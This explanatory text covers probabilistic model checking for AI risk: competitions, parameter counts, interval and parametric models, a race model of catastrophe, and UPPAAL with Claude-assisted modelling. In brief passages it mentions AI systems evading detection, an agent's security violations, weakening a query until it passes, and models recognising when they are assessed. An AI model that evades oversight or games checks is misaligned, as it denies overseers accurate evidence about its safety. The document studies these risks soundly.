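The 2023 QComp turned to harder problems, where Andriushchenko and colleagues describe tool support as "in its infancy". It had 19 tools in ten categories, but only six categories included experiments. The POMDP category had three test problems, and the categories for parametric models and for robust decisions under uncertainty had no experiments.

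There seems to have been no QComp since, though researchers still use its benchmark set. *On the Continuity of the Probabilistic Bisimilarity Distance* (2026) tests a new algorithm on all the DTMCs in the set that the algorithm could handle on a laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory. Models with continuous quantities have a separate competition. *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Abate, Akbarzadeh and colleagues, 2025) introduces simplified benchmarks for it because some of the tools could not be compared directly before.

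### Counting the inputs

Any of these programs can easily solve a scenario model with ten states, but supplying its numbers is not trivial. If each state offers three actions and each action can lead to four next states, the model has 120 possible moves.

| Formalism | Numbers needed |
|---|---|
| LTS | none |
| MDP | $10\times3\times(4-1)=90$ probabilities |
| CTMDP | $10\times3\times4=120$ rates |
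| Timed automaton with one clock | up to 130 time limits |

The MDP needs three probabilities per action instead of four because the four must add up to one. The 120 rates of the CTMDP contain the same 90 probabilities plus 30 average waits, one for each action in each state, so an analyst who already has a defensible MDP needs only a third more numbers for a CTMDP. Moving from an LTS to an MDP requires many more new numbers, because the analyst must supply all 90 probabilities. Giving the model a longer memory also adds many numbers. Adding a single yes-or-no fact to the state, such as whether there has been a warning, can double the 90 probabilities to 180.

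The timed automaton's 130 limits are an earliest time for every move and a longest stay for every state. Most of them are optional, whereas an MDP is incomplete if a probability is missing. Leaving out a limit only allows the automaton more behaviour, so a proof that the looser automaton is safe still holds when the limit is added.

The numbers may also depend on one another. Jackson and colleagues point out that ten parameters have 45 pairwise correlations; by the same count, ninety parameters have 4,005. They also point out that most current risk models assume independence. This assumption is rarely justified for AI systems, because one that is good at writing malware is probably also good at evading detection.

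For example, an analyst might think that an AI system's success rate on each of an attack's three steps is equally likely to be 10% or 50%. If the three rates are independent, the expected chance that the whole attack succeeds is $0.3^3=2.7\%$. If one capability determines all three, it is $(0.1^3+0.5^3)/2=6.3\%$, although the expected rate for each step is 30% in both cases.

One could model the correlations, but Jackson and colleagues warn that this may add parameters so uncertain that they defeat the purpose. Participants in their workshop also doubted that the available data justify more detailed models, which can give a false sense of accuracy.

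### Ranges instead of guesses

An *interval* model accepts a range wherever the analyst can't defend a single number. Take the exposed AI agent from the earlier example. It finishes with probability 0.3 per step, but its chance $p$ of a violation is now known only to lie between 0.1 and 0.3. Otherwise it stays exposed. The probability of an eventual violation is

$$v(p)=\frac{p}{p+0.3},$$

which is 0.25 at the lower end and 0.5 at the upper end. In a larger model, the program extends the Bellman equation. At every state it picks the most or the least favourable probabilities within the ranges that still add up to one.

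When the model also contains decisions, the analyst has to say on whose side the uncertainty is. In the *cooperative* reading the unknown probabilities help the decision-maker, and in the *robust* reading they work against the decision-maker. If the operator cuts the agent's network access, the eventual violation probability is 1/3. Leaving it on is better if $p$ is below 0.15 and worse if $p$ is above, so the range doesn't settle the question. A robust policy cuts the network, because 1/3 is better than a possible 1/2. (This takes the numbers for the disconnected agent as known, which they may not be either.)

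Small ranges in a model's probabilities can produce a large range in its result. Volk, Heck and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm*, analyse a children's game in which the players roll a die to collect all the fruit from four trees before a raven arrives. With a fair die and the best strategy, they win 63% of the time. If the probability of each face can be anywhere from 5/36 to 7/36 instead of exactly 1/6, their chance of winning ranges from 43% to 80%. Volk and colleagues note that this uncertainty about the die matters much more than how the players choose their fruit. It also matters more than numerical precision in this game, since loosening Storm's stopping rule from a millionth to 0.1 only moved the answer from 63% to 58%.

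A *parametric* model keeps the unknown as a symbol, so the analyst can work backwards from a requirement. If a regulator tolerates at most a 40% probability of an eventual violation, solving $p/(p+0.3)\le0.4$ gives $p\le0.2$, and the developer needs evidence that $p$ is at most 0.2. The formulas soon become unmanageable, though. Volk and colleagues find that the formula is already very large for a version of the game with 90 states. Storm can instead divide the possible parameter values into regions that meet the requirement and regions that don't, without writing out the formula.

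A parametric model also gives an unknown probability the same value everywhere its symbol appears. Suppose that harm requires a reviewer to dismiss a genuine alert and then take a false one seriously, and that the reviewer dismisses either kind with the same probability $p$, between 0.1 and 0.3. The parametric model gives this sequence a probability of $p(1-p)$, which lies between 9% and 21%. An interval model may use a different value at each alert, so its bounds are 7% and 27%, which include every possible value but are wider than necessary.

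The result is only as reliable as the ranges. If 90 ranges are each 95% confidence intervals, an average of four or five will miss the true value, so the final range does not have 95% confidence. Ranges from expert judgement can also be too narrow.

When the question stays the same and only the numbers are in doubt, it is better to use ranges for them than to switch to a richer formalism. Moving the exposed agent into continuous time would add an average wait to each state, but the eventual violation probability would still be 25% to 50%. If that range includes the level at which someone would act, as it does for the network switch, the analyst needs better evidence about $p$. Otherwise, the simple model is enough to decide whether to act.

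### When the arrows are wrong

Using ranges instead of exact numbers doesn't fix a model that leaves out a possible move. Many estimates of AI risk multiply the probabilities of a fixed series of steps. The best-known example is the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith's 2021 model of power-seeking AI, in which catastrophe requires six things to go wrong. Such a product doesn't represent time, so it can't include a race between the catastrophe and a solution to AI misalignment.

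One comparison used the answers to a 2022 survey of people interested in AI risk to measure how much this matters. The median answers put a catastrophe between 2054 and 2057 and a solution in 2060, too late to help. But the answers varied widely, and about a fifth put the solution first. When the dates were drawn at random from the answers instead of set to the medians, the solution sometimes came first, and the estimated risk of catastrophe from an out-of-control AI fell from 9.8% to 6.7% with the same step probabilities. In the second model, inventing AI in 2070 instead of 2024 would roughly halve the risk, an effect that simply multiplying the step probabilities can't show.

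The lower figure isn't necessarily better. Part of the drop comes from scenarios in which something else, such as a nuclear war, happens first. The second model also assumes that a single discovery removes the danger completely, and the small survey it relies on is no more reliable than before. But getting the same drop in the original model would require cutting the probability of one of its steps by about a third, and people argue at length over changes of that size.

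As in the alert procedure, the distribution of the waiting times also matters. If a catastrophe would come after exactly 30 years and a solution after exactly 35, the solution always comes too late. If both waiting times are exponential with those averages, the solution comes first 46% of the time, and a 10% risk falls to 5.4%.

An analyst can test for such effects by building two structures from the same estimates. Jackson and colleagues recommend comparing models with different assumptions, since a disagreement between them shows which assumption matters most. Building several models takes more work than building one, though less than it did until recently.

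### One model read in four ways

The model checker UPPAAL can interpret the same network of timed automata in four ways, which Dolog, Larsen and colleagues (2026), in *UPPAAi*, set out as follows:

| Reading | How the open choices are settled | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Timed automaton | the program covers every possibility | yes or no, with an example run |
| Stochastic timed automaton | by chance | an estimated probability with a confidence interval |
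| Timed game | an opponent makes the moves the controller doesn't control | a strategy that works against every opponent, if there is one |
| Timed MDP | the controller chooses and chance does the rest | a good strategy, learned from simulated runs |

For the pause agreement, the first reading would show whether a breakout is possible, and the second would show how likely it is if everything happens at random times. In the third, the program would search for an inspection policy that prevents every breakout, and in the fourth, for one that does well against a cheat who starts cheating at a random time.

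Switching from the first reading to the second is perhaps too easy. If the modeller gives only an upper limit on a wait, UPPAAL by default treats every wait up to that limit as equally likely. A rule that responders must pause an agent within 30 minutes then produces an average response time of 15 minutes in the model, even though nobody has measured response times. The modeller can replace the default with measured values, but UPPAAL will produce a probability even if they don't.

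In UPPAAi, an extension of UPPAAL, a language model writes and edits the automata and queries, and UPPAAL checks them. Dolog and colleagues tried it with Anthropic's Claude in seven case studies. In one, Claude found two bugs in a model of cars changing lanes that the researchers had repeatedly failed to fix. In another, it built a model of the spread of COVID-19 with one automaton per person, then CTMC and differential-equation versions, and showed that the three were consistent. A third session, about a machine that sorts boxes, took 17 minutes.

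Claude also made mistakes, and UPPAAL caught some of them. In a study of network schedules, Claude predicted that a message would miss its deadline with probability 1/64. Simulation estimated the probability at between 2.7% and 3.8%, and an exhaustive search then found a second failing case, which raised Claude's figure to 2/64, or about 3.1%. In the same study, the answer again depended on the model's structure. The schedule was robust when each device's clock had a small constant offset, but giving every event its own random timing error produced violations even with perfect clocks.

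These are single sessions judged by the tool's own developers, so they do not measure how often such help succeeds. Dolog and colleagues also warn that a language model can choose the wrong abstraction, state a property that is trivially true, or weaken a query until it passes. One of their safeguards is to break the model on purpose and trust a property only if the check then fails.

No such check exists for the numbers. In a study of a storm water pond, Claude supplied the rainfall figures. Its scenarios had 34 to 108 millimetres of rain a day, while Denmark averages about 2, and Claude pointed out that they were stress tests. UPPAAL can learn a good controller for that weather, but it can't check whether the weather is realistic.

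Language models can also estimate probabilities in place of human experts. According to Jackson and colleagues, their estimates can be coherent and plausible, but nobody has shown that they are accurate for AI risks. Neither their estimates nor those of human experts can be checked against a record of past catastrophes. Asking AI systems how dangerous AI systems are is also circular, particularly if more capable ones learn to recognise when they are being assessed.

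For some parts of a scenario, though, we can collect better evidence. If the exposed agent's per-step violation probability is really about 0.2, observing about 250 independent steps in that state would narrow the estimated range from 0.1–0.3 to about 0.15–0.25. The eventual violation probability would then lie between 33% and 45%, which is just enough to justify cutting the network.
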